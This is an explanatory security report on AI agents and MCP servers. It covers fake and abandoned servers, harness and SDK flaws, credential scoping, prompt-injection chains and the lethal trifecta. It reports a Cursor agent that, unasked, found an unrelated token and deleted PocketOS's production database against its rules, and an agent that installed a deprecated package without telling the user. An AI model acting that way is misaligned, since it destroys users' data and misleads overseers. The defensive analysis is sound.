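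A remote server can't normally open the user's files, but Anthropic points out that its behaviour can change at any point after the user approves it. Anthropic continually reviews the servers in its own directory and advises users to treat all others as untrusted.

In Kraishan's census, 51% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed the description, software packages or web address in their public entries between versions. For 41%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the listed names stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Most silent changes were rewritten descriptions, many of them presumably harmless.

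The more worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their registry name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan believes most were routine moves. But a user can't tell a move from a takeover from the registry alone, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the server. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures don't include changes in what the tools do.

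### Why Cowork runs local servers outside its virtual machine

Claude Cowork originally ran everything, including the agent and its local servers, inside a virtual machine, while the user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. No process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, so neither a persuasive planted instruction nor a tired user could obtain one.

Anthropic first moved the agent out of Cowork's virtual machine, because Cowork was unusable whenever it failed to start. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, since the code the agent writes still runs inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit and maintain there.

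A local Model Context Protocol server runs on the host, outside the agent's virtual machine. It can read files outside the selected folder, and the virtual machine's network allowlist doesn't apply to it. The keychain is also on the host. If someone selects a folder of invoices and then adds a local calendar server, the agent's code is still limited to that folder, but the calendar server acting for the agent can read files elsewhere on the host.

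Anthropic now treats local servers like any other software a user might install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. Its other desktop product, Claude Desktop, already worked this way. The change probably also benefits companies, because their security software can monitor a program on the host but not one inside the virtual machine.

Still, the decision fits poorly with Anthropic's reason for building the virtual machine. Cowork is for people who don't write software, and Anthropic argued that they shouldn't have to judge whether a shell command is safe. Judging whether a stranger's server is safe is at least as hard. A company that gives Cowork to its staff would do better to approve a short list of local servers, or none, than to let each employee choose.

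### How the supply of tools has grown

Few people used MCP servers before 2025, since Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers created by February 2026. About 4,900 tools existed in January 2025. Over the same period, monthly server downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million.

Stein had a language model sort the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. Human checkers agreed with the model's labels about 80% of the time. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of usage rose from 27% to 65%.

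"Usage" here means downloads from two public package registries. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. The figures leave out remote servers and the connectors built into chat products, but include every reinstall by an automated nightly job. They are good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that can act, but they don't show that 65% of agents' tool calls change anything.

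Action tools make up only 36% of the tools developers have published, so their larger share of downloads reflects what people choose to install. General-purpose tools, mainly ones that control a browser or a whole computer, account for most of the increase. These tools are the hardest to limit. A user can allow or forbid a single-purpose tool by name, such as one that transfers cryptocurrency, but a browser tool has the same name whether it downloads a useful file or malware.

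Stein also found that 62% of the servers created in February 2026 showed signs of AI assistance in their first month, up from 6% in January 2025. AI assistance lets people publish servers faster than anyone can review them, though it doesn't make those servers unsafe. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 over the same 13 months.

By July 2026, the protocol's main software kits were getting almost half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol. That count includes automated downloads, so it is a poor measure of how many people use MCP.

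### Fake servers that acted before any tool call

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported on 3 December that criminals had published servers posing as tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges. The security company Apiiro, which found them, ran one in an isolated test on Windows. As soon as the agent started it, the server launched one program that steals data and another that replaces a copied cryptocurrency address with one of the attackers' addresses.

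The malware ran before the agent called any tool, so neither a prompt to approve the first call nor a model that resisted every planted instruction would have stopped it. The user could have avoided it only by not starting the server, though running the server in a container or virtual machine with no wallet or passwords inside could have limited the theft.

The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November. This total does not measure victims' losses, and Apiiro published no count of victims. A victim had to find the server on GitHub and connect it to an agent, but the attackers had made that likely. One of their projects came up first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run.

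They had also made the projects look popular and busy. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on them, 1,222 appeared to be fakes created in batches, and a bot had written nearly all the code changes. Even genuine stars are a poor guide to safety. In Kraishan's census, star counts had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses the scan found, although the most popular tenth of servers did somewhat better than the rest.

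### Agents that installed abandoned servers

Sometimes the agent chooses the server. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, November 2026) describes sessions that researchers at the security company Glow reviewed. In one example, the user wanted a server for GitHub. GitHub maintains one, but the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic whose code is archived and will get no more security updates.

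The researchers looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the old name from its model's training data, and in the other 2%, the user had asked for the package by name. These percentages do not show how often agents make this mistake, but it occurred in several products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

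They also found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a browser. An attacker could plant an instruction that makes the server run any command on the computer, even though the user had approved only web browsing. The researchers had seen no attacks that used this flaw. They reported it to the maintainers, but it was not fixed because the server has not been maintained since May 2025.

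Developers and automated jobs have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Telling the agent to check first may not be enough. In one session, the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Harnesses could refuse such packages or warn about them, including the ones already installed. Until more harnesses do this, the user should give the agent the exact name of the server to install.

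### A remote server that could run code on the user's machine

A remote server normally can't run anything on the user's computer, but a flaw in the harness can remove that protection. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes such a flaw in OpenCode, Anomaly's coding agent. If a developer on Windows signed in to a malicious remote server, the server could run code on their machine with their level of access. The flaw also affected Linux programs running under Windows, but not macOS or ordinary Linux.

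The server supplies the web address of its sign-in page, and OpenCode passed that address through a command shell to open it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids this. An attacker could have exploited the flaw later by taking over a server that was safe when the developer added it, or by buying its expired domain. Having the server in the settings did not trigger the flaw, which took effect only at sign-in.

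Anomaly fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September. Pillar Security, the security company that found it, published the details on 19 October. Anomaly issued no security notice and described no security fix in the release notes. Vulnerability scanners therefore don't flag the older versions, so users have to check the version number themselves.

Anomaly considers servers a user configures to be outside its trust boundary. That is reasonable for a local server, which can run code anyway, but much less convincing for a remote one, because people who add a remote server expect its code to stay on the operator's machine. MCP's own security policy similarly excludes some attacks between a harness and a local server, but not if an attacker can reach the same code remotely.

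### A procedure for admitting a server

OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), from a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends finding servers through safe channels, sandboxing them, granting as little access as possible and keeping people involved in approval. Combined with the advice from Anthropic, Kraishan and the protocol's maintainers, this gives a procedure in seven steps:

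1. Name the task that needs the server. If a built-in tool or a server with a narrower purpose can do it, use that instead.
2. Get the server from the organisation whose service it connects to, by following a link on that organisation's own website. Don't rely on a search result, a star count or the agent's suggestion, and check that somebody still maintains the code.
3. Record the exact version of a local server and the host address of a remote one. Review the source code and verify the publisher's signature where there is one. If the version or address changes, decide again.
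4. Allow only the tools that the task needs. Refuse all others, including any that the server adds later.
5. Isolate a local server from files and networks it doesn't need. Read the full command that will start it before agreeing. For a remote server, create a login with narrow permissions.
6. Try the server on fake data, in an environment that holds no real credentials, and watch which files it opens and which machines it contacts.
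7. Decide when to remove the server and who will do it. Removal includes the program, its entry in the settings and its login.

The start command is a concern because, according to Model Context Protocol's proposal on one-click installation, some harnesses let a user install a local server from a link and could run a command hidden in that link without showing it. The protocol's guidance now requires harnesses that offer this feature to show the whole command, warn that it will run code on the user's machine and wait for approval.

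Reviewing the code and running the trial take the most work, and someone adding a server for an afternoon's project will rarely do either. Getting the server from its official source and running it in a container take a few minutes and would have helped against the fake servers. The official source would also have led the developer to GitHub's maintained server. Only an updated harness could reliably have stopped an attack through the OpenCode flaw, because a server could have passed every step and turned hostile later.

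A trial on fake data has a similar weakness, because a server can behave well during the trial and badly afterwards. A remote server can do so without any update on the user's machine. Deleting a server also may not remove everything it installed. The fake cryptocurrency servers, for example, left a program on the victim's disk that would have remained.

### What an audit can find

An automated audit can examine a server's code without running it (static analysis) or run the server and record what it does (dynamic analysis). *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that does both. Its static scan searches code and tool descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such as running commands or writing files. Its dynamic scan starts the server in a container and sends it hostile inputs, while a monitor in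 the Linux system records commands, file access and network connections.

In a test on nine servers that outside developers had made vulnerable on purpose, the dynamic scan flagged all nine, while the static scan flagged only the two written in Python. The other seven were in JavaScript, which the static scan can't read. The test therefore provides almost no evidence of how well static analysis works on code it can read.

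The nine-out-of-nine result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test included no safe servers. A scan that flagged everything would have done just as well. Five of the servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, even though their problems were as different as outdated packages and a misleading name. The scan may have been reacting to something these servers had in common, such as how they start, rather than to each one's flaw.

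In a separate test on 491 examples of tool poisoning, mcp-sec-audit flagged 367, or about 75%. Huang and colleagues also report a 100% detection rate, but only on examples containing the signs the program looks for. They acknowledge that disguised code can escape the static scan and that harmless code can trigger it.

Kraishan measured false alarms by checking 294 of the census scanner's findings by hand. Only 165, or 56%, were real. The scanner was right in 39 of 42 cases when it reported that a server didn't specify an exact version of the outside code it used, but in only 7 of 42 when it reported that an attacker could inject commands. Judging whether an attacker can inject commands requires tracing how the program uses a value, which a search for patterns can't do. After correcting for such errors, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers have a serious weakness, down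 from 11.1%. Most of these servers accept network connections without checking who is connecting. One person did all the checking, so the corrected figures depend on that person's judgement.

Audits are most useful for comparing what a server can do with what its task requires. If a server meant to look up exchange rates also writes files, somebody should find out why. But a file server has to write files, and a scan can't show whether it will write the wrong ones. A dynamic scan also detects only what happens while the scan is running. Windows malware, like that in the fake servers, might do nothing in a Linux container.

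### A proposal for signed admission

An MCP harness normally accepts whatever list of tools a server sends. Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, proposes that the harness check each server before making any call to it. The server would publish a signed document stating its identity and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. The harness would verify the signature against a list of keys its operator trusts, and refuse the server if the key was unknown or not authorised for that class.

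The harness would also keep a list of permitted tools for each server and refuse all others. It would record each decision in a log designed to reveal tampering. Enclawed already includes these checks in its own products, although by default the open-source edition warns about a server that fails its check instead of blocking it. The checks are still only a proposal for MCP as a whole, and other harnesses ignore the signed document.

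The list of permitted tools works even if the server's operator does nothing. Google runs an MCP server for Gmail but doesn't publish a document of this kind. Enclawed connects to it with a list that permits reading and drafting mail, so if the agent follows a planted instruction to delete every message, the harness blocks the request before it reaches Google. Users can already get much of this benefit from the tool permissions in products such as Claude Code.

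The signature covers the server's name, publisher, version, data class and permitted addresses, but not its code or tool descriptions. A remote server could therefore change what its tools do and still present a valid document. Metere lists revocation, a way to withdraw a document before its signing key expires, as future work. In Metere's tests, the system refused every forged document and every unlisted tool, but the tests covered only the admission checks. Metere states that the system doesn't stop an admitted server from misusing its permitted tools, and doesn't check the content that passes through it.

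### Hostile content from an honest server

A server with no malicious code can still pass malicious instructions to the model, because it returns content that other people wrote. A mail server returns emails from strangers, and a GitHub server returns files that anyone may have written. Anthropic writes, "An audited connector isn’t the same as audited data", and gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a README containing planted instructions into the model's context.

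Fixing a server's version, checking its signature and reading its code protect against bad code, but not against a hostile email that arrives later. Anthropic therefore recommends inspecting what tools return before the model reads it, with the same care as for web pages. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can do this, and a small, fast model is enough. The check misses some attacks and adds a delay, which Anthropic accepts because an attack may leave no sign in the log.

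The risk also depends on the type of result a tool returns. The protocol lets a server declare the format of its results, and harnesses should check results against it. A temperature returned as a number can't contain an instruction, but the body of an email can contain anything the sender wrote. When a tool has to return free text, a sub-agent can read it and report only specific facts, such as a date and an amount. This helps only if the main agent trusts the report no more than the email, since an attacker who controls the email can influence the sub-agent too.

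Anthropic also recommends limiting what the agent can do after it has read hostile text. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete records, even if it tries to follow a planted instruction to do so. But it could send those records to a stranger if another server in the session offered an email tool, so Model Context Protocol treats the risk as a property of the whole session, not of any one server.

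## Limiting what each credential can do

A read-only login protects a database because the database itself rejects deletions, whatever the agent's sandbox allows. A remote service receives a request and the token, key or login sent with it, but no information about which folders the agent may write to or what the user asked for. If the credential permits the operation, the service carries it out.

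A sandbox can stop a request from leaving the machine or keep a credential where the agent can't read it. Once a request gets out with a valid credential, the damage it can do depends on the credential's scope, meaning the operations and resources it permits. An agent that can write to only one folder and contact only one address can still delete a company's customer records if that address belongs to the database host and the agent holds an administrator's token.

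### Inherited authority and the confused deputy

A process automatically inherits the permissions of the account it runs under, which is called ambient authority. A tool for tidying text could therefore also read the user's login keys. The program doesn't have to specify which permission it is using, because the operating system checks only whether the account has one that allows the action.

This can create a confused deputy, a program that somebody misleads into using its own authority for them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right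 to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. He favoured using capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. Under that system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no user would have held one for the billing file.

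An agent is easier to mislead than a compiler, because a stranger's email can be enough. It can also misuse inherited authority with no attacker involved. Giving the agent a credential created for the task, instead of the logins already on the machine, is the nearest practical equivalent to Hardy's remedy.

### Six choices

Whoever creates a credential can limit it in up to six ways, depending on what the service offers:

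| Choice | A narrow setting | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Read the logs but not delete them | The agent leaks what it reads |
| Resources | One project | Damage inside that project |
| Environment | The test system only | Damage to live data, if the two systems share storage |
| Lifetime | One hour | A destructive call in the first minute |
| Intended recipient | One named service | Misuse at that service |
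| Revocation | The owner can cancel it immediately | Whatever the holder did or created before then |

The limits on operations, resources and environment apply to every use of the credential, including mistaken use by the agent. Restricting its lifetime and recipient, and being able to revoke it, mostly limit what a thief can do. A company that replaces permanent administrator tokens with one-hour ones shortens the time a thief can use a stolen one, but its agents can do as much damage as before.

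### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database, apparently the same nine-second deletion that Jarmak cites. The founder described it in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th.

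The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided, without asking, to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The deleted volume held the production data.

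The backups attached to the volume disappeared too, so PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked. Afterwards, it wrote that it had broken this rule and had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The deletion is better evidence that a written rule doesn't limit what a token can do.

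Crane and Railway disagree about the token. According to Crane, Railway had no narrower tokens to offer, and every one was "effectively root", with full control. Railway's reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) lists four kinds of access:

- an account token, which works in every workspace the user belongs to;
- a workspace token;
- a project token, which the user can narrow to one environment;
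- a login for outside applications, with permissions that the user grants individually.

PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

Even a carefully chosen token might not have prevented the deletion. As Abdelwahab describes them, the three kinds of token differ in where they work, not in which operations they permit. If the domains belonged to the production service, a token limited to production could have managed them and still deleted the production volume. Letting a token manage domains but not delete volumes requires a limit on operations, which Crane asks for along with limits on environment and resource.

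Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware both report that PocketOS has all its data back. Crane's post predates the recovery, as do early summaries such as the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which lists significant data loss.

Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delays the deletion of attached backups. Unlike the confirmation step that Crane wants, a delay still helps when a tired user confirms the wrong thing.

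Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's remote MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose the projects an agent can reach. These are improvements on a permanent token in a file. But an agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

### Backups outside the agent's reach

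Crane describes Railway's volume backups as "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". At least one backup has to be stored where the agent's credentials can't change or delete it. A backup in another building or with another company is still at risk if the same login can delete both copies.

Railway did have such a backup. It keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups, and the agent's token evidently couldn't destroy them. But Crane couldn't rely on these copies, because the old interface had removed the backups from view and Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible more than 30 hours after the deletion.

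The provider's copies may also not cover the next accident. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot for that kind of event. A 48-hour delay on deleting volumes doesn't help when data is deleted inside the database, because the volume remains in place.

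A safer arrangement is a separate backup account whose login is never on a machine where an agent runs. The backup job can copy data out of production with a read-only login, so production holds no credential for the backup store. If production has to send the copies, its credential should let it add new ones but not change or delete old ones, or shorten how long the store keeps them. Someone should also restore a copy from time to time to check that it works. Restoring from a daily backup can still lose a day of bookings, compared with the three months that PocketOS's customers faced losing.

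The agent doesn't need to read the backups either. They contain the same personal data as the original, so an agent that can read them could leak that data even if it can't delete them.

### Where to keep the credential

PocketOS's agent could use the token because it could find it. In sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another Railway forum thread, a customer remarked that people should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. That is good advice, but few developers could list every file on their computers that contains a key. There are four common arrangements:

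| Where the credential is | What can read it | What the agent can still do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A file or environment variable | Any process under the user's account, unless a sandbox blocks it | Anything it permits, including sending it to someone else |
| Present during setup, then removed | Programs that run during setup | Nothing, unless setup left a copy behind |
| A keychain on the host, outside the agent's virtual machine | Host programs that the keychain allows | Ask a host program to use it |
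| A token for one session | The session, or a proxy acting for it | Anything it permits, until it expires |

A program passes its environment variables to every program it starts, which is convenient but risky. If a shell's environment includes a database password for a test script, every other command the agent runs from that shell gets the password too.

Removing secrets before the agent starts, as Codex's cloud version does, gives the strongest protection of the four. It suits tasks such as editing and testing code, where only the installation step needs a login, but not tasks that require the agent to query a live service.

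For that kind of job, another program can hold the credential and make the calls for the agent. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, where code in the virtual machine can't copy them. But a host program that makes any call the agent requests is a deputy in Hardy's sense. It needs its own list of permitted operations, or an attacker can use a planted instruction to do what they would have done with a stolen credential.

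A per-session token, such as the one Cowork's proxy checks, is of little use to a thief once the session ends. Expiry alone would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the deletion took nine seconds and even a one-minute token would still have been valid.

### Mittwald

Sometimes the credential isn't on the user's machine. Mittwald, a German web host, ran a remote MCP server that let AI assistants manage the customers' websites. The server handled a session token for each customer who used it, which is proof that the customer has already logged in.

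David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, reconstructs the attack from Mittwald's incident report and FAQ. An attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October 2026, then spent several days behaving like an ordinary customer. On 27 October, the attacker registered a new account and five minutes later used the flaw to read other customers' tokens. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and switched the server off.

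Each token gave its holder the owner's full rights in Mittwald's control panel, including access to every project the owner could reach. Mittwald counted 56 compromised customer projects. It found no sign that anyone had published customer data. However, some projects showed traces of the attacker retrieving files, databases or mailboxes, according to *Mittwald gehackt*, a post by Cyberdine Systems, another hosting company.

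Customers could not have prevented this by confining their own agents, even to a virtual machine with a one-line allowlist, because the tokens were on Mittwald's server. Two-factor authentication didn't help either, because customers had already passed that check when Mittwald issued the tokens. The blast radius of an attacker inside a shared server is the combined rights of everyone whose token is stored there.

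Tokens with narrower permissions would have helped. An agency that connects an assistant to one client's website does not need to expose its other clients' sites, and an assistant that only reports on traffic does not need permission to make changes. Shorter token lifetimes would have helped less, because the attacker had access for eight days and could have read new tokens as customers logged in.

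Mittwald revoked every token and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution. But a thief with a customer's full rights can create new means of access that still work after the stolen token is revoked. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, reports that the company told anyone who had used the server after 27 October to assume a compromise. They had to look for unfamiliar keys and remote-login users, and replace any passwords stored in their projects for databases, mail accounts and outside services. A thief with one customer's token could therefore reach accounts at companies unconnected with Mittwald.

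As of 13 November, Mittwald hadn't explained the flaw, and the MCP server was still offline. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that the fault could lie in the company's own code or in open-source MCP software. Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, believes the attacker used AI because only seconds passed between some of the steps, though ordinary scripts are just as fast. A second attack, overnight from 11 to 12 November, came through a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald said it had found no evidence of access to internal systems.

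Other shared servers have had trouble isolating users from one another. In June 2025, the project-management company Asana took its MCP server offline because of a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to another, with no attacker involved (UpGuard, 2025). In a July 2026 bulletin on flaws in an MCP server for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems, IBM (2026) advised operators of shared installations to admit only trusted users if they couldn't update immediately.

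*MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a similar flaw in the official TypeScript kit for building MCP servers. The kit uses a number to match each reply to its request, and every client starts counting from zero. If a developer created one server object at startup and shared it among all clients, one customer's reply could go to another. The kit's own examples had used this pattern.

### How MCP's authorization rules changed

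MCP's rules for remote logins build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an account without sharing their password. The user signs in at the account's login service, called an authorization server, which issues a token to the harness. The harness then sends the token with each call to the MCP server. Local servers usually get their credentials from environment variables instead, so the rules don't apply to them.

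The specification added OAuth in March 2025. A revision that June required the harness to name the server each token was for, so that a server receiving the token couldn't use it elsewhere. In November 2025, another revision let servers request more permissions when a task needed them, so the user didn't have to grant everything at the start.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the changelog for the July 2026 revision, lists the latest authorization changes as minor. Most of them address a risk of connecting one harness to many MCP servers, which may use different login services. A hostile server can try to make the harness confuse two of these services and send one service's secrets to the other.

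Login services should now include their identity in their responses, and the harness must check it whenever it is present. The harness must store each credential under the identity of the service that issued it and never use it with another service. If an MCP server moves to a new login service, the harness must register again.

The identity check has a gap because a login service may still leave its identity out of its responses. In its account of the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) says that harnesses will be expected to reject such responses in a future version, and it urges login services to prepare.

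The July revision also discourages dynamic client registration, in which a harness signs itself up with each login service it uses. The preferred replacement is a document that the harness's developer publishes at a fixed web address, where the login service can look it up. The old method still works with login services that don't support the new one.

The revision also removed MCP's own session identifiers, so an attacker can no longer steal them from a server that follows it. This wouldn't have protected Mittwald's customers, whose stolen tokens were logins to the hosting control panel. None of these rules set how much a token permits, which is still up to the service that issues it and the user who consents.

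### Two flaws in the official software kits

Developers mostly rely on software development kits to follow the rules, and both of the main kits had authorization flaws in autumn 2026. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes the flaw in the Python kit. When an application built with that kit connected to an MCP server, it requested the details of the login service from the server and didn't always check them. A malicious server could direct the application to a login service the attacker controlled. The application would then send that service its client secret, a long-lived password that identifies the application, along with the one-time codes that protect a login.

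With these, the attacker could get a valid token from the real login service, with all the application's permissions. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, demonstrated the full exchange in a test. Anyone who had to sign in saw the genuine login page, so they had no reason to be suspicious. Unattended applications gave up their credentials without anyone signing in. In both cases the application was a confused deputy, using its authority for the attacker.

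The maintainers released fixes on 7 September in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. For two kinds of unattended login, the fix has no effect until the developer also names the login service that the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning about this, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. Developers also have to clear old stored registrations. If the application may have connected to an untrusted server, they need to change the client secret and revoke the application's tokens.

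The second flaw was that, until a fix on 20 October, MCP servers built with the TypeScript kit didn't check whether a token was meant for them, as Cornelißen explains. Many companies have one login service for all their internal systems, so a valid token for the canteen's ordering system, say, could also have opened the MCP server for the customer database. Here too the update alone isn't enough, because the new check is off by default. The developer has to supply the server's expected identity and make the code that verifies tokens report whom each token was for. If the developer does only the first, the server refuses every request.

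Someone who only uses an agent can't see any of this. But they can keep the application up to date, connect it only to servers they trust, and avoid granting broad permissions, since a stolen token carries whatever they granted.

### The user's identity or the agent's own

An agent that acts for somebody can use that person's login or its own. Companies do both, and each option has a serious argument in its favor.

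An agent that uses its user's login can reach only what the user can. A company's existing rules about who may read the payroll or approve an invoice apply to the agent without further work. This limit held even in Asana's bug, where, according to UpGuard, exposure stayed within the kinds of project and task that the MCP user had permission for. Cloudflare's agents use their users' logins, and labels distinguish the agents' changes from the users' own.

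Giving a shared agent its own identity can break that ceiling. Suppose a company's office assistant serves every department, so its account can read every department's files. Unless the assistant checks each user's own rights on every request, it becomes another confused deputy, and an intern who isn't allowed to see salaries can get them by asking.

People usually have far more access than any one task needs. If an agent fixes spelling mistakes using an engineer's account, it may also be able to delete a production database, a right meant only for the engineer. An agent with its own account can have narrower rights than its user. The company can also switch that account off without locking the user out, and can tell from the logs whether the agent or the user took an action.

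The better designs combine the two. The service gives the agent a token that names both the user and the agent, and allows an action only if both have the right to it:

permitted actions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do

If an action requires both the user and the agent to have permission, an intern's assistant can't read salaries that the intern isn't allowed to see, and an engineer's spelling agent can't delete the database even if the engineer can. OAuth has an extension for tokens that record who is acting for whom, but every service the agent uses has to check both identities, and many services accept only one.

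In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US advise organisations to give each agent its own verified identity and short-lived credentials. They warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems, and want a person to approve high-impact actions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for least privilege in its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Under this rule, which also covers agents, users and the processes acting for them get only the access that their assigned tasks require. The rule predates language-model agents and is hard to apply to them. In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity and authorization, NIST asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict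 what it will need to do.

An organisation can start by issuing a credential that covers only the parts of the task it can predict. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, so it needed no credential that could change production. If a task turns out to need more access, the agent can stop and ask, and a person can issue a second credential for that one step, though this takes some time. Someone working alone on a service that offers only full-access tokens has worse options. They can keep the token off the machine where the agent runs, make the risky changes by hand, or move to a provider that offers narrower tokens.

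## Working out the combined reach of a deployed agent

A company might have one person review a new agent's folders, another its network allowlist, and others its MCP servers and tokens. The agent can pass every review and still be unsafe as a whole, because what one executor returns can determine what the agent does with the next. Reviewers therefore also need to assess the agent's combined reach, which is everything it can read, change or send using all its executors and credentials.

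*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 142 studies of coding agents and found that risk rises with an agent's authority, while most proposed defences address one threat in isolation.

### Safe parts in an unsafe combination

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines a failure that the security company Snyk reported in an agent with two MCP servers. One server fetched web pages and the other converted files to text. An instruction planted on a web page could lead the agent to read private files through the file server and send them to a stranger through the web server. No message broke the protocol's rules, and each call in the log looked valid on its own. Someone reviewing either server alone would have had no reason to consider the combination of private files and strangers' web pages.

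The same thing can happen without an attacker. Chen and colleagues list "side-effect amplification", in which harmless actions add up to a harmful chain, as a separate class of failure from prompt injection. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured one form of it by giving five models 147 tasks and eight trusted MCP servers, including ones for files, databases, a browser and a shell. The study placed fake keys and passwords in the workspace and recorded each time one appeared in something the agent wrote elsewhere.

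Some tasks, such as copying everything in a project, required the agent to copy secrets. In the others, the user wanted only a summary, report or script, and the agent could have left the secrets out. It included them in 11.5% to 41.3% of those runs, depending on the model. The agent needed both read and write access to do the work, so no permission setting on a single tool would have prevented the copying.

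The data's path predicted this copying better than the choice of model did. Across all tasks, GPT-5.4 copied secrets in 74.4% of the runs that saved material from a browser, but in none of the runs where secrets were only near the files it was working on. A database query can leave out the password column, whereas a browser returns the whole page and the agent has to remove any passwords itself.

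Detailed instructions with examples cut GPT-5.4's unnecessary copying from 13.9% to 0.3% of runs, but they worked less well on the two other models that Li and colleagues tried. A general reminder about privacy had little effect. The researchers also tested a guard that tracks secrets between calls and removes them from whatever the agent writes. On the browser tasks, it lowered one model's rate from 79.5% to 51.3%.

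The researchers designed all the tasks, and newer models may do better. Many of the copies went no further than another folder on the same machine, but a key copied there can still leak later, for example when the agent pushes that folder to a public repository.

### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a short test for dangerous combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties:

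- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal data.

An agent that can read untrusted content, access private data and send data out can follow a planted instruction to leak that private data. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this attack.

A single tool can supply more than one property. An email tool lets the agent read private messages and lets any stranger send text to the model. As of June 2025, GitHub's MCP server supplied all three properties because it could read public issues and private repositories and create pull requests. The outbound route is the easiest to overlook, since even loading an image or offering the user a link can carry data to another machine.

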